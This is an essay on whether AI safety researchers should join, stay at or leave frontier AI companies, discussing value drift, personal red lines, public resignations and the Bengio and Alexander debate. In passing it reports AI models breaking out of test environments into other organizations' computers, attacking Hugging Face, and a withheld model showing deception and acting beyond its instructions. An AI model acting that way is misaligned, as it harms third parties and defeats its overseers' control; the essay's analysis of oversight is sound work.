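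Zarkesh believes that Anthropic hires altruistic people and that Dario Amodei cares deeply about the world, but he thinks this is part of the problem. If staff believe that their company is more likely than its competitors to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. He gradually became disturbed by how strong the case had to be for any decision that might make Anthropic fall behind.

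He describes Anthropic's strategy as changing step by step. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. Eventually, by his account, people there came to see pushing toward self-improving AI as desirable. He also cites the company's removal of a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions. This gradual change is what we would expect if Arendt's argument is right, though new facts about rivals could have justified some of the steps.

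Zarkesh's most original point is that Anthropic has an incentive to think badly of its competitors. It justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it doesn't trust others to lead, so the more charitably its staff view OpenAI, the weaker that justification becomes. People whose identity depends on doing good also find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may do harm. Zarkesh writes that he did not appreciate how motivated his own reasoning was until he had left. While still at Anthropic, he had called its culture a "hive mind", according to *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* on the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), but he did not yet see that its distrust might be turning important partners into enemies.

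The incentive could matter a lot in negotiations over slowing down. Zarkesh expects every method of slowing down to favour some companies over others and to have real technical flaws. Anthropic's staff could therefore reasonably object to almost any of them, and might not be able to tell whether they were objecting on the merits or because they would lose their lead. He says other companies' preferences will reflect their interests too.

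People can have an incentive to distrust OpenAI and still be right to distrust it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly, so they thought this before they had a company to defend. Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, including delaying its next large training run, that it would not have made if staying ahead always came first. Still, his letter gives good reason to check Anthropic's opinion of its rivals against evidence from people who don't work there.

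### Changing one's mind for good reasons

Insiders may come to agree with their company because the company is right, which is why Carlsmith would not rule out learning from his colleagues. A promise never to change one's mind would protect against pressure, but keeping it could mean ignoring good evidence.

Outsiders also face group pressure. Zarkesh spent the three months after he left in hundreds of conversations with staff at other companies, people in AI safety and journalists. IT之家 reports that this made him more certain he had been right to leave. He may have learned things he had missed because of Anthropic's culture. But he had also just given up a lot by leaving, which is a reason to want the decision to look right, and many of the people he met had their own reasons to dislike Anthropic. Outside organizations can also have a financial interest in the companies. One writer on an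 effective altruism forum worried that groups meant to oversee Anthropic would soon depend on donations from its staff.

Nobody seems to have measured how often people's values drift in these jobs. In one online discussion, a campaigner for pausing AI guessed that, generously, one in ten safety researchers who joined a company would keep their original aims and have a useful influence. The campaigner had once considered placing people who cared about wild animals in American government agencies, but decided against it after interviews and a study of historical cases, partly because even fairly senior officials had little discretion. Another commenter thought that far more than a tenth of the effective altruists who took high-paying jobs in order to donate had kept their values, but acknowledged having no data. That commenter also thought the comparison was limited in an important way, because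 a bank's aims are merely unrelated to an altruist's, while an AI company's plans may directly oppose them.

Whether joining is worthwhile depends heavily on how many recruits keep their aims. Suppose a researcher who keeps her aims does 10 units of good, and one who loses them does 2 units of harm by helping the company race. If one in ten keep their aims, 100 recruits do 100 units of good and 180 of harm, for a total of −80. If half do, the total is +400. With these numbers, recruiting does more good than harm if more than one in six recruits keep their aims.

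Anecdotes are a poor guide to how often the job changes people's judgment, because we hear more from people who leave in protest and write letters about it than from people who gradually stop objecting. Zarkesh says that few people leave Anthropic, but low turnover could mean either that staff have lost their independence or that they have good reasons to stay. Better evidence would come from surveying recruits about AI risk, their employer and its rivals before they start and every year after, and comparing their answers with those of similar people who took jobs elsewhere.

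Marks says senior staff at Anthropic tend to be more worried, and Hubinger has publicly agreed with Coxon. Both count against the simplest version of the charge, that the job lulls people into thinking AI is safe. But Zarkesh describes a different change, in which people remain afraid of AI and become more convinced that their own company must build it first. Asking staff how dangerous they think AI is would not reveal this change.

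### Protecting judgment before the job starts

Carlsmith took precautions to protect his judgment, in addition to the terms that protect his public writing. He had already published many of his core views on AI, so he and others can compare them with what he says later. He also plans to stay in touch with people who hold a variety of views.

Carlsmith intends to keep his lifestyle and financial commitments at a level where he would be comfortable if he left Anthropic or its shares lost value. This would make it easier for him to resign, but he would still be richer if the company did well, and he accepts that some risk remains. One reader asked why he would take shares at all, given that his job might require him to conclude that further training was unsafe. Refusing them would remove more of the conflict. An employee who doesn't want to go that far could sell vested shares whenever the rules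 allow and plan as though the unvested ones were worth nothing.

Carlsmith is prepared to leave if he can't write as he wants, but he might lose the wish to write anything critical, and then he wouldn't feel restricted. If he concludes that taking the job was wrong, he hopes simply to admit the mistake and leave, but his November 2025 announcement sets no date for deciding and names no one else to judge whether it was.

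A fixed date helps because it forces a decision that a busy person would otherwise put off. It works better still if the person will leave on that date unless they can make a fresh case for staying. They should avoid a date just before a large block of shares vests, though this is impossible where shares vest every few months.

Thomson ended his article with a story about Henry Stimson, a former Secretary of War. When asked how to bring peace to the world, Stimson is said to have recommended bringing able men to Washington who believed peace was possible, working them until they stopped believing it, and then replacing them with others who still did. Fixed terms at AI companies would also bring in new people who still believed they could change the company, but the companies would keep losing their most experienced safety staff, who are scarce.

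### What makes a red line hard to reinterpret

A red line is an event that a person decides in advance will make them leave or take some other drastic step. Halberstadt advises people to announce their red lines before starting a job, so that friends can enforce them. This works only if the friends can tell when the company has crossed one, and with many natural wordings they can't.

| First version | How it gives way | Harder to reinterpret |
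|---|---|---|
| I will leave if the company becomes reckless. | Each step looks only slightly worse than the last. | I will leave if the company withdraws its written promise to pause. |
| I will leave if it releases a dangerous model. | The company decides what counts as dangerous. | I will leave if it releases a model without publishing the test results it promised. |
| I will leave if I can't speak freely. | I stop wanting to say anything awkward. | If I publish no criticism of the company for a year, two friends outside it will review whether I should stay. |

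The versions on the right refer to events that people outside the company can see. This matters because a researcher may not be allowed to tell her friends about a private decision, which leaves only her colleagues to help her interpret it.

A red line should also not depend on a term that the company will define later. Carlsmith mentions complaints that Anthropic trained models at a higher danger level before it had defined the "warning sign evaluations" its safety policy called for. He also mentions complaints that it narrowed a security requirement to exclude employees who already had access to its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He had not looked into the details and thought the choices might have been reasonable, but he concluded that voluntary policies are of limited use if companies can revise them, even when they follow their own procedures. A personal red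 line is also of limited use if the employee can change it when the company reaches it.

Red lines that people reach early are easier to keep than those they reach late. Thomson observed that people who take part in a decision acquire a stake in it, which grows with each related decision until changing their minds would mean repudiating everything they had done before. Someone whose only red line is the release of a catastrophically dangerous model will reach that line after years of helping to build the models that led up to the dangerous one.

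A precise red line can force people to leave even when they have a good reason to stay. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic has already removed its commitment to pause on its own, so anyone who had adopted the first red line in the table would have had to leave. They might have thought the removal was justified because pausing alone would only hand the lead to a worse company. A firm red line would have stopped them from acting on that argument, whether it was a good one or a rationalization.

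A person can leave room to learn by allowing changes to the original document only on a scheduled review date, in writing, and with the agreement of someone who has no stake in the company. The document should also list the evidence that would justify a change. For example, the person might write that a treaty with inspections would make the company's own promise to pause unnecessary, but that a rival's faster progress would not.

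A researcher who sets red lines can commit to steps short of resignation, such as refusing a particular task, asking for a transfer or publishing her disagreement. She is more likely to take these steps than to resign the first time something goes wrong, and taking them early shows her whether the company will tolerate them.

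## What have insiders changed by staying, speaking out and leaving?

Since 2023, staff at AI companies have asked for computing power, signed letters, held back models and resigned in public. Some of them got what they wanted, but it is hard to tell whether this was because of what they did, since the companies were also under pressure from investors, rivals, journalists and governments.

Insiders deserve more credit for a change if the company did the particular thing they asked for, did it soon afterwards and had little other reason to do it. The table gives a rough judgment of the main cases by that standard.

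| Date | What insiders did | What followed | Credit due to insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Two senior OpenAI researchers secured a promise of compute for safety | The company closed their team ten months later | High for the promise, which achieved little |
| November 2023 | Nearly all OpenAI staff threatened to leave | Sam Altman returned as chief executive | High, shared with Microsoft and investors |
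| April to May 2024 | Former OpenAI staff exposed the promises of silence it demanded | OpenAI released them from the promises | High, shared with a journalist |
| July 2026 | More than 1,100 AI company employees asked for ways to pace AI | Some chief executives called for a slowdown | Uncertain |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic | Enormous publicity | High for the publicity, low for any new policy |
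| September 2026 | OpenAI's safety tests found deception in a new model | OpenAI cancelled the release | Probably high |
| November 2026 | Nothing that outsiders know of | Anthropic delayed a training run | Unknown |

### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised them 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over the four years.

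The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had in mid-2023. If a company's compute doubles every year, that amount is a tenth of its total after one year and a fortieth after three. OpenAI also published no schedule, so outsiders could not tell whether the team was getting its share.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had become a lower priority than products. People who knew the team told a reporter that the company had repeatedly refused its requests for compute and had never delivered the share it promised.

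The two leaders probably deserve most of the credit for the promise, since few companies would volunteer such a number. Outsiders could hold OpenAI to it, and the company suffered some embarrassment when it fell short. But the promise did not get the team much compute. OpenAI would have found it harder to neglect a promise of a fixed amount each quarter that an outside auditor could check.

### The week staff brought Altman back

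OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. He was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board, including Sutskever, who had signed the letter himself.

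No other group of insiders at an AI company has forced so large a change so quickly. Microsoft helped by offering jobs to everyone who wanted to leave, which made the threat easy to carry out, and investors also wanted Altman back. Many employees had money at stake too, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion.

This success is awkward for people worried about safety, because the staff used their power to remove most of the people who could overrule Altman. Those people sat on the board of a nonprofit that was supposed to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its profits. The directors did not say at the time that they had dismissed Altman over safety, but one of them, Helen Toner, said in 2024 that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

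The directors might have achieved little by holding firm, since the same researchers could have continued their work at Microsoft, with no nonprofit board above them. Still, the episode gives reason to doubt that employees as a group will restrain a company. The blogger Scott Alexander has proposed that researchers unionize, but a union of all the staff might have voted for Altman too, because safety researchers are a small minority at every large AI company.

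### Ending the promises of silence

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as AI became more powerful. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and threatened in its documents to take vested equity from those who refused. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

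The journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms in Vox in May, and Altman apologized. Within a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the promises or take their equity, and Kokotajlo kept his.

Insiders can claim much of the credit here. They objected to a specific practice, the company dropped it within days of the exposure, and nothing suggests it had already planned to. They also relied on Piper, and on other former employees who gave her documents. It helped that Sutskever and Leike had resigned that same week and reporters were already asking what was wrong.

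The change reduced the financial risk of speaking out for others. Axios reported that Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI when he publicly accused it of gambling with people's lives. Under the old terms, he might have had to give up that equity to make the accusation.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former AI company staff tried to go further. *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) reports that they signed a letter asking AI companies to let employees raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted protection for employees who went public after other routes had failed. California gave some AI company staff legal protection of this kind in 2025, though legislators had many reasons to act besides the letter.

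OpenAI meanwhile lost many of the people best placed to use such protections. Kokotajlo said that nearly half the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI left within several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Those who stayed would be freer to criticize the company if they later left, but they had fewer allies inside it.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the research. They did not threaten to leave or stop work.

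OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause some training soon afterwards, and Nolan describes this as partly a response to the letter. But that summer both companies had also admitted that their models had broken out of test environments and into other organizations' computers. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reports that they paused some evaluations to add monitoring and other precautions. The break-ins gave both companies enough reason to pause even without a letter from their staff.

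The pauses were also limited. OpenAI told reporters that on August 28, exactly a month after the letter, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. In September, some chief executives called for a slowdown. The letter had made this easier by showing that many of their employees would approve. By early December, no government had turned these calls into a binding limit on how fast companies could develop AI.

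Researchers may have had more influence on what their companies did in politics. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that favoured the AI industry and that some researchers had openly criticized. Employees say they also helped move the company from resisting regulation toward working with legislators. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill in California on independent auditing.

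Curi attributes this influence to a shortage of elite researchers, some of whom have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An investor in OpenAI told her that chief executives have to prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep such people. The shortage gives the most bargaining power to researchers who make models more capable, and less to the safety staff a company can more easily do without.

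An OpenAI spokesperson gave a different explanation, saying that the company welcomed internal debate but that its policies ultimately depended on how quickly its technology was advancing. Other people close to the companies told Curi that executives had adapted because the public was turning against AI and some regulation looked inevitable. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. Each of these people had a motive, since employees like to think they matter, the company prefers to appear to act on evidence, and a frustrated source may find it convenient to blame the staff. The cancelled donation is the easiest change to credit to researchers, because they had criticized that group.

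OpenAI also dismissed three employees on October 1 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and said they had broken the trust needed to keep its systems safe. Curi treats this as a sign that the company would tolerate only so much dissent. If the allegation was true, though, the dismissals may be weak evidence of how OpenAI treats employees who object without leaking anything.

### Coxon's resignation

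Coxon was 27 and had studied mathematics before spending three years in pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He had thought Anthropic was the more cautious company, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Because he worked on capabilities, his departure took labour away from the race without reducing Anthropic's safety staff.

His reasons became clearer in October, when New York Magazine published interviews with him and seven other former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese account of the interviews, says the work at first felt to him much like other mathematical research. He had assumed he could leave the philosophy and strategy to others. Then he looked at what the next models were expected to do and realized he might be afraid of them. He feared that within one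 or two generations, models could come up with research ideas as good as a person's and carry them out almost unsupervised.

Coxon made up his mind because of a conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the company's plans for the coming year. He recalled that some of the people involved no longer expected regulation to arrive in time and had even less hope of international cooperation. He had assumed that all of society would be taking superintelligence seriously by the time it was close.

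Coxon announced his resignation on September 8 in a post reproduced in full in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026). He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to get there first. He called this a gamble that no private company should take. He was optimistic about agreements between American companies to slow down, but thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

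Coxon asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to demand different conditions. He did not tell them to quit.

He left Anthropic after four months with no equity, because it starts to vest after six. This made it hard to accuse him of exaggerating AI's power in order to raise the value of his shares. But he kept his OpenAI equity, so he still had some financial interest in the industry he was criticizing.

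Huamani says the post reached more than 100 million people overnight. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that it had 159 million views two days later, and that Evan Hubinger's reply agreeing with it had 41 million.

Some journalists thought Coxon had revealed very little. Fortune (2026) quotes Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting" and wanted proof of specific negligence that someone could correct. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on either company, because he had disclosed nothing secret about what they did. Coxon himself told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners.

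The critics are right that the post was not evidence of misconduct. It was a judgment about a race the companies were running openly. It did show that someone who had worked on the models at both companies found the plan unacceptable, and the replies showed that others agreed.

We can fairly safely credit Coxon with the publicity, but he was very lucky with his timing. Another Anthropic safety researcher had resigned in February 2026, distressed by the pace of AI, and caused only what Newton calls a minor stir. Hubinger had been giving similar warnings for years. Since February, OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts other people's AI models, and Anthropic had become one of the most valuable companies in the world. Two days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called racing ahead at all costs "absurd", as Axios reported. Many people were ready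 to listen when Coxon, who had just given up a great deal of money, published a short, frightening statement.

His effect on lawmakers is harder to find. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him publicly, but Newton reports that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already announced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation two days after the resignation, but it concerned the attack on Hugging Face. Coxon probably made both efforts more prominent, but they would have begun without him.

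### Benton and Robinson

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about ten days before Coxon resigned. He had planned to explain his departure later, but Coxon's post prompted him to do so at once. He was moving to METR, a testing nonprofit.

Benton thinks governments will not find the will to restrain AI while only the companies can see what their most advanced systems are doing. A company could lose control of its systems, or reach the point where AI rapidly improves itself, without the public ever knowing. He wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving and to report accidents and near misses. He also wants independent assessors to check whether the companies follow adequate safety rules.

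It is too early to credit Benton's move with any such change. METR had already investigated the Hugging Face attack before he arrived, and in the same week as his post, Anthropic announced that it had hired METR to examine its own models' break-ins. So the companies were opening up a little to METR without his help. But an outside group can do more with that access if it employs someone who knows how a company's safety team works, and such people are scarce.

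David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later and gave his reasons in The Atlantic. In his three and a half years there, he had led work on the company's framework for handling dangerous abilities and overseen the safety reports for twelve major releases, so few people had been closer to OpenAI's decisions about whether a model was safe enough.

Robinson praised his former colleagues but wrote that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next without the care he thought it needed. He said OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, but that this stops being acceptable when an error could be disastrous (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a catastrophe. He said the staff were too busy with the next release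 to consider changes that large.

OpenAI replied that it was already tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring, so Robinson can't take credit for these measures. They also fall short of what he asked for, since a company can monitor its models better and still release them just as fast.

### What the people who left have in common

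The eight people New York Magazine interviewed left AI companies in different years. Some left because they feared losing control of AI, others because they objected to military work, and others because they thought they could study AI's effects on jobs better from outside. Most had known about the dangers before they joined. Huxiu concludes that they had lost trust in the companies and their leaders.

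Kokotajlo's experience is the most discouraging for anyone who plans to stay and persuade. He said OpenAI's leaders were good at listening to everyone's concerns, saying they agreed and then doing nothing. That leaves an employee with no open disagreement to resolve. He also described a problem he called moral debt. A company says it must first build the technology it fears, to gain power and credibility that it will later use to do good. It can keep putting off the promised good for as long as it has rivals.

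Jeff Wu worked at OpenAI for six years, including on the superalignment team, then moved to Anthropic and later left there too. He thought OpenAI played down the most extreme risks of AI and talked up its benefits, while Anthropic stressed the danger and how irresponsible its rivals were. Both companies then concluded they should build more powerful AI.

Another of the eight, Miles Brundage, had led policy research at OpenAI. After leaving in 2024, he founded AVERI, which works on independent auditing of AI companies. If companies or governments adopt such audits, he will have changed more by leaving than he could have with a resignation letter.

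These interviews are good evidence about why some people lose faith in their employers, but not about how often staying works, because everyone interviewed had left. They also don't show that people left because of a particular safety policy. One former OpenAI researcher has said that distrust of the leadership was a significant reason for leaving and the company's safety policies were not.

### Releases that safety staff stopped

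On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a product it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI had earlier described Astra as state of the art in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity.

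This is the best recent evidence that safety staff can stop a release. Without people testing for deception, OpenAI would not have had the results that Jain cited. But in September 2026 the company was also under investigation in the Senate, and another rogue model would have done it great harm. The test results were decisive then, but they might have counted for less if the company had been under less pressure.

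OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, only about seven weeks after the cancellation. If the new model was safer, safety staff spared the public a worse one with only a modest setback to the company. A company can still use a model internally after cancelling its release, although Jain said that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe there too.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and set off the commercial race anyway. Anthropic's restraint may have delayed the race by several months, but a single company could not prevent it.

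Safety staff have also failed to slow releases. In 2024, OpenAI employees told the Washington Post that the company had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* cites a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. The company said it had dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but her dismissal may have made her colleagues more careful about what they opposed.

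### Six weeks, or two to three days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

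The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, modeled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026). It estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks.

Delaying one training run by six weeks can set a company back by much less than six weeks overall, because its computers can do other work while they wait. Its researchers can also use the time to improve their methods on smaller models, so that the large run goes better when it starts. The delay doesn't slow rivals, and one of them may reach the dangerous capabilities first.

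Two or three days still have some value, because they give the AI safety field as a whole six to nine person-years of work. But most of the benefit depends on what Anthropic does with the six weeks. The delay could be worth far more than the forecast suggests if Anthropic fixes a weakness that would have let someone steal the model, but it will be worth little if Anthropic only postpones the same run. The delay might also make it easier for a rival to do the same, which is hard to include in a model of timelines.

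It is unclear how much credit insiders deserve for the delay. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. It came four months after the employees' letter and twelve weeks after Coxon resigned, and several of Anthropic's senior safety researchers had said publicly how worried they were. Any of this may have influenced him. Staff may also have argued for a delay in private and won. If so, the delay is one of the best arguments for staying, but people outside the company cannot use it because they cannot confirm what happened.

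### A physicist who left the bomb project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. He thought the Allies needed one to deter Hitler from using his. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and he asked to leave. He is the only scientist known to have left the project at Los Alamos for reasons of conscience.

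Rotblat stopped helping once his reason for helping had gone. People who defend the race by pointing to rivals would have to do the same if those rivals really stopped. In a 1985 essay, he recalled why others had stayed. Some were curious to see whether the bomb would work and put off any objection until after the test. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral scruples about it and were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

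His departure had no visible effect on the bomb, which the project first tested seven months later. The authorities forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving and let them believe he was worried about his wife in Poland.

Another physicist, Leo Szilard, stayed and protested. In July 1945 he organized a petition asking the president to restrict the use of the bomb, and about 70 scientists signed it. President Truman probably never saw it before the United States bombed Hiroshima. Neither leaving in silence nor petitioning in secret worked. Both men were dealing with a wartime government that controlled who could hear them, while Coxon and the 1,100 signatories could address the public directly.

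Rotblat's influence came later. He turned to medical physics and in 1957 helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons in private. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Leaving the project gave him a moral standing that his colleagues lacked, but he needed decades of work to use it. Historians can't separate the effect of Pugwash from everything else that led governments to sign arms control treaties.

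Rotblat's example only partly supports leaving. He left the Manhattan Project after Germany, the rival he feared, had given up its bomb programme. Someone who resigns from an AI company today leaves while its rivals are still racing, so their reason for joining may still apply.

### Why the record is lopsided

Newspapers can report a resignation because it has a date, a name and usually a letter. A harm prevented inside a company often has none of these. If an engineer notices that a monitoring system misses some kinds of misbehaviour and persuades a manager to fix it, the company may treat the matter as confidential, and the engineer may never learn whether the fix was needed.

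Public cases therefore probably understate what people achieve by staying. Press reports cover many famous departures but only a handful of cancelled releases, so anyone who counted only those reports might wrongly conclude that leaving works better.

But outsiders also don't hear about failures inside companies when managers overrule a safety researcher who then says nothing. Robinson worked on the safety reports for twelve releases before he told the public that the process was not careful enough. Companies also have reason to publicize the times they were careful, especially before they sell shares or negotiate with a government. Defenders therefore cannot assume that the unreported cases are mostly successes.

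The downsides of leaving are just as hard to see. We can count Coxon's 159 million views, but not the bad decisions Leike might have prevented by staying at OpenAI, or the ones he prevented at Anthropic instead.

Researchers can partly correct for this in their own case by writing down each decision they tried to influence, what they expected to happen without them and what the company did, and then asking a colleague who opposed them whether the account is fair. After two years, a list of real changes is a better reason to stay than the memory of being listened to.

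Outsiders need the companies to keep similar records. In aviation, pilots and air traffic controllers can report near misses confidentially to a system that NASA runs, so investigators can learn from them. Benton's proposal that AI companies report their near misses could do the same for AI. If the reports also recorded who had raised concerns and whether managers had listened, they would show some of what safety staff achieve without resigning.

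## Should safety researchers quit, stay or organise?

Researchers deciding in autumn 2026 whether to stay had no such records to go by, but they had plenty of advice. On October 8, Yoshua Bengio published his letter asking those who put safety first to leave. Three weeks later, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that if everyone worried about AI left, humanity would lose its best fallback plan. Others responded to him throughout November, and that month he also argued for a researchers' union.

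### Bengio's letter

Bengio writes that he is not judging people who stay. He accepts that they have real reasons to stay, chiefly that staff have far more information and resources than the public. He asks them to consider honestly whether they want to be part of an effort that may be pushing humanity toward catastrophe.

Bengio's main reason for leaving is that safety work at the companies is not doing enough to slow the race, because it sometimes conflicts with their goal of making the next model easier to ship. He has also lost faith in the executives. At the UN Security Council, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei gave speeches much like his own, and Altman said that "we have a choice in front of us", but Bengio thinks the heads of the companies do not act as if they believe they have one. He rejects the argument that America must beat China, and each company's claim that only it can be trusted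 to go first, because he thinks no country or company is ready to build AI safely. He doesn't expect enough regulation in time, even though the companies ask for it.

The letter does not discuss who would fill the empty posts. If a company replaces a worried researcher with an unworried one, as Halberstadt expects, the race goes on at the same speed and the company's safety work gets worse. Bengio's case therefore depends on what people do after they leave. He suggests they join LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded in 2025, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design and will not scheme against people. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, but he told readers that it lacked time and "people like you".

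So Bengio was recruiting, and he was open about it. He has no shareholders, but he has staked his reputation on LawZero's approach and needs experienced staff to make it work. Researchers who doubt that approach have less reason to take his advice. LawZero also could not employ everyone he was addressing. If each researcher cost $500,000 a year in pay and computing power, $200 million would support 100 people for four years, and Olson had counted about 373 safety staff at just four companies. Bengio says he has a plan to secure billions more.

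### Alexander's two plans

Bengio wants people to leave and build something safer. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, attacks a more general idea, which he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He describes it as the belief that companies, countries and individuals can act ethically only by stopping work on AI and warning others, with no plan for what happens if the race continues. On this view, all employees who take the danger seriously should quit, whether they work on capabilities or safety, and even if they think their employer is better than its rivals.

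Alexander sorts the ways humanity might get through the arrival of superintelligence into two groups. Plan A is a global pause, ideally lasting decades, during which people would work out how to align AI, make humans more intelligent, or strengthen the pause so that it could last indefinitely. Plan C is for a world that fails to agree on a pause. The companies that take alignment seriously would stop together for as long as their joint lead over the nearest careless company allowed. They would spend that time on alignment research and then, just before the careless company caught up, release a system they hoped was aligned. Both plans are broader than Greenblatt's Plans A and C.

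The companies would wait until the last moment because they would learn most from studying AI that is just short of superintelligence. Alexander calls this dangerous and says the companies would have to get many subtle things right. He prefers Plan A, but he thinks it is hard to find anything better than Plan C if no pause comes in time.

Plan C depends on careful companies getting as far ahead as possible, having the best alignment teams they can get, and using their lead for alignment. Mass resignations would damage all three. The careful company's lead shrinks if worried engineers leave, and it makes worse use of whatever lead it has if worried alignment researchers leave. The people who remain may also be less willing to insist that the company stop. Alexander thinks people are proposing to give all this up for at most a tiny increase in the chance of a global pause.

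His argument goes further than Halberstadt's, which defended only alignment jobs. If a careful company's lead is valuable, someone worried about AI also has a reason to do capabilities work there, and that reason gets stronger the more difference they make. The argument that someone else would do the work anyway can't justify this, because it assumes they make little difference.

### How much would Plan A have to gain?

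A simple formula shows what Alexander and his critics have to estimate:

chance that things go well = pA + (1 − p)C

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a global pause (p) is 10 percent, the chance that things go well with one (A) is 80 percent, and the chance that they go well without one (C) is 40 percent. The total chance that things go well is then 44 percent, and 36 points of that come from worlds with no pause. If mass resignations raise p to 12 percent but lower C to 30 percent, the total falls to 36 percent.

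For small changes, p has to rise by (1 − p) ÷ (A − C) points to make up for each point lost from C. The table keeps A at 80 percent.

| Chance of a global pause (p) | Chance things go well without one (C) | Rise in p that makes up for losing one point of C |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 2.25 points |
| 10% | 5% | 1.2 points |
| 50% | 40% | 1.25 points |
| 50% | 5% | 0.67 points |

One person's resignation changes both chances very little, but the same ratio applies. Someone who thinks Plan C is nearly hopeless also has little to lose by abandoning it. In the second row, destroying Plan C would lose only 4.5 points. So people who share the same values and expect a resignation to have the same effects can still disagree about quitting because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

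### Who has to prove what?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, starts from the presumption that someone helping to build a thing that might kill everyone should stop, and ideally tell others to stop, unless they have a very good reason to continue. He accepts that a pause may well not happen and that humanity should be ready for that, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that resignations hurt Plan C in the way Alexander fears. He thinks extreme forms of the strategy might hurt it, but he expects reasonable ones to help both Plan C and Plan A, though he is unsure.

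The burden of proof matters only when it is unclear whether a researcher would help or harm by staying, which Mowshowitz thinks is often the case. His presumption against helping to build the AI means that the researcher should then leave. Alexander would instead have them compare the odds of helping and harming. Mowshowitz's presumption is hard to resist for a pretraining researcher, who is plainly building the AI. An alignment researcher can reply that they are trying to make it less likely to kill anyone, so whether the presumption applies to them depends on whether their work also helps the company build it.

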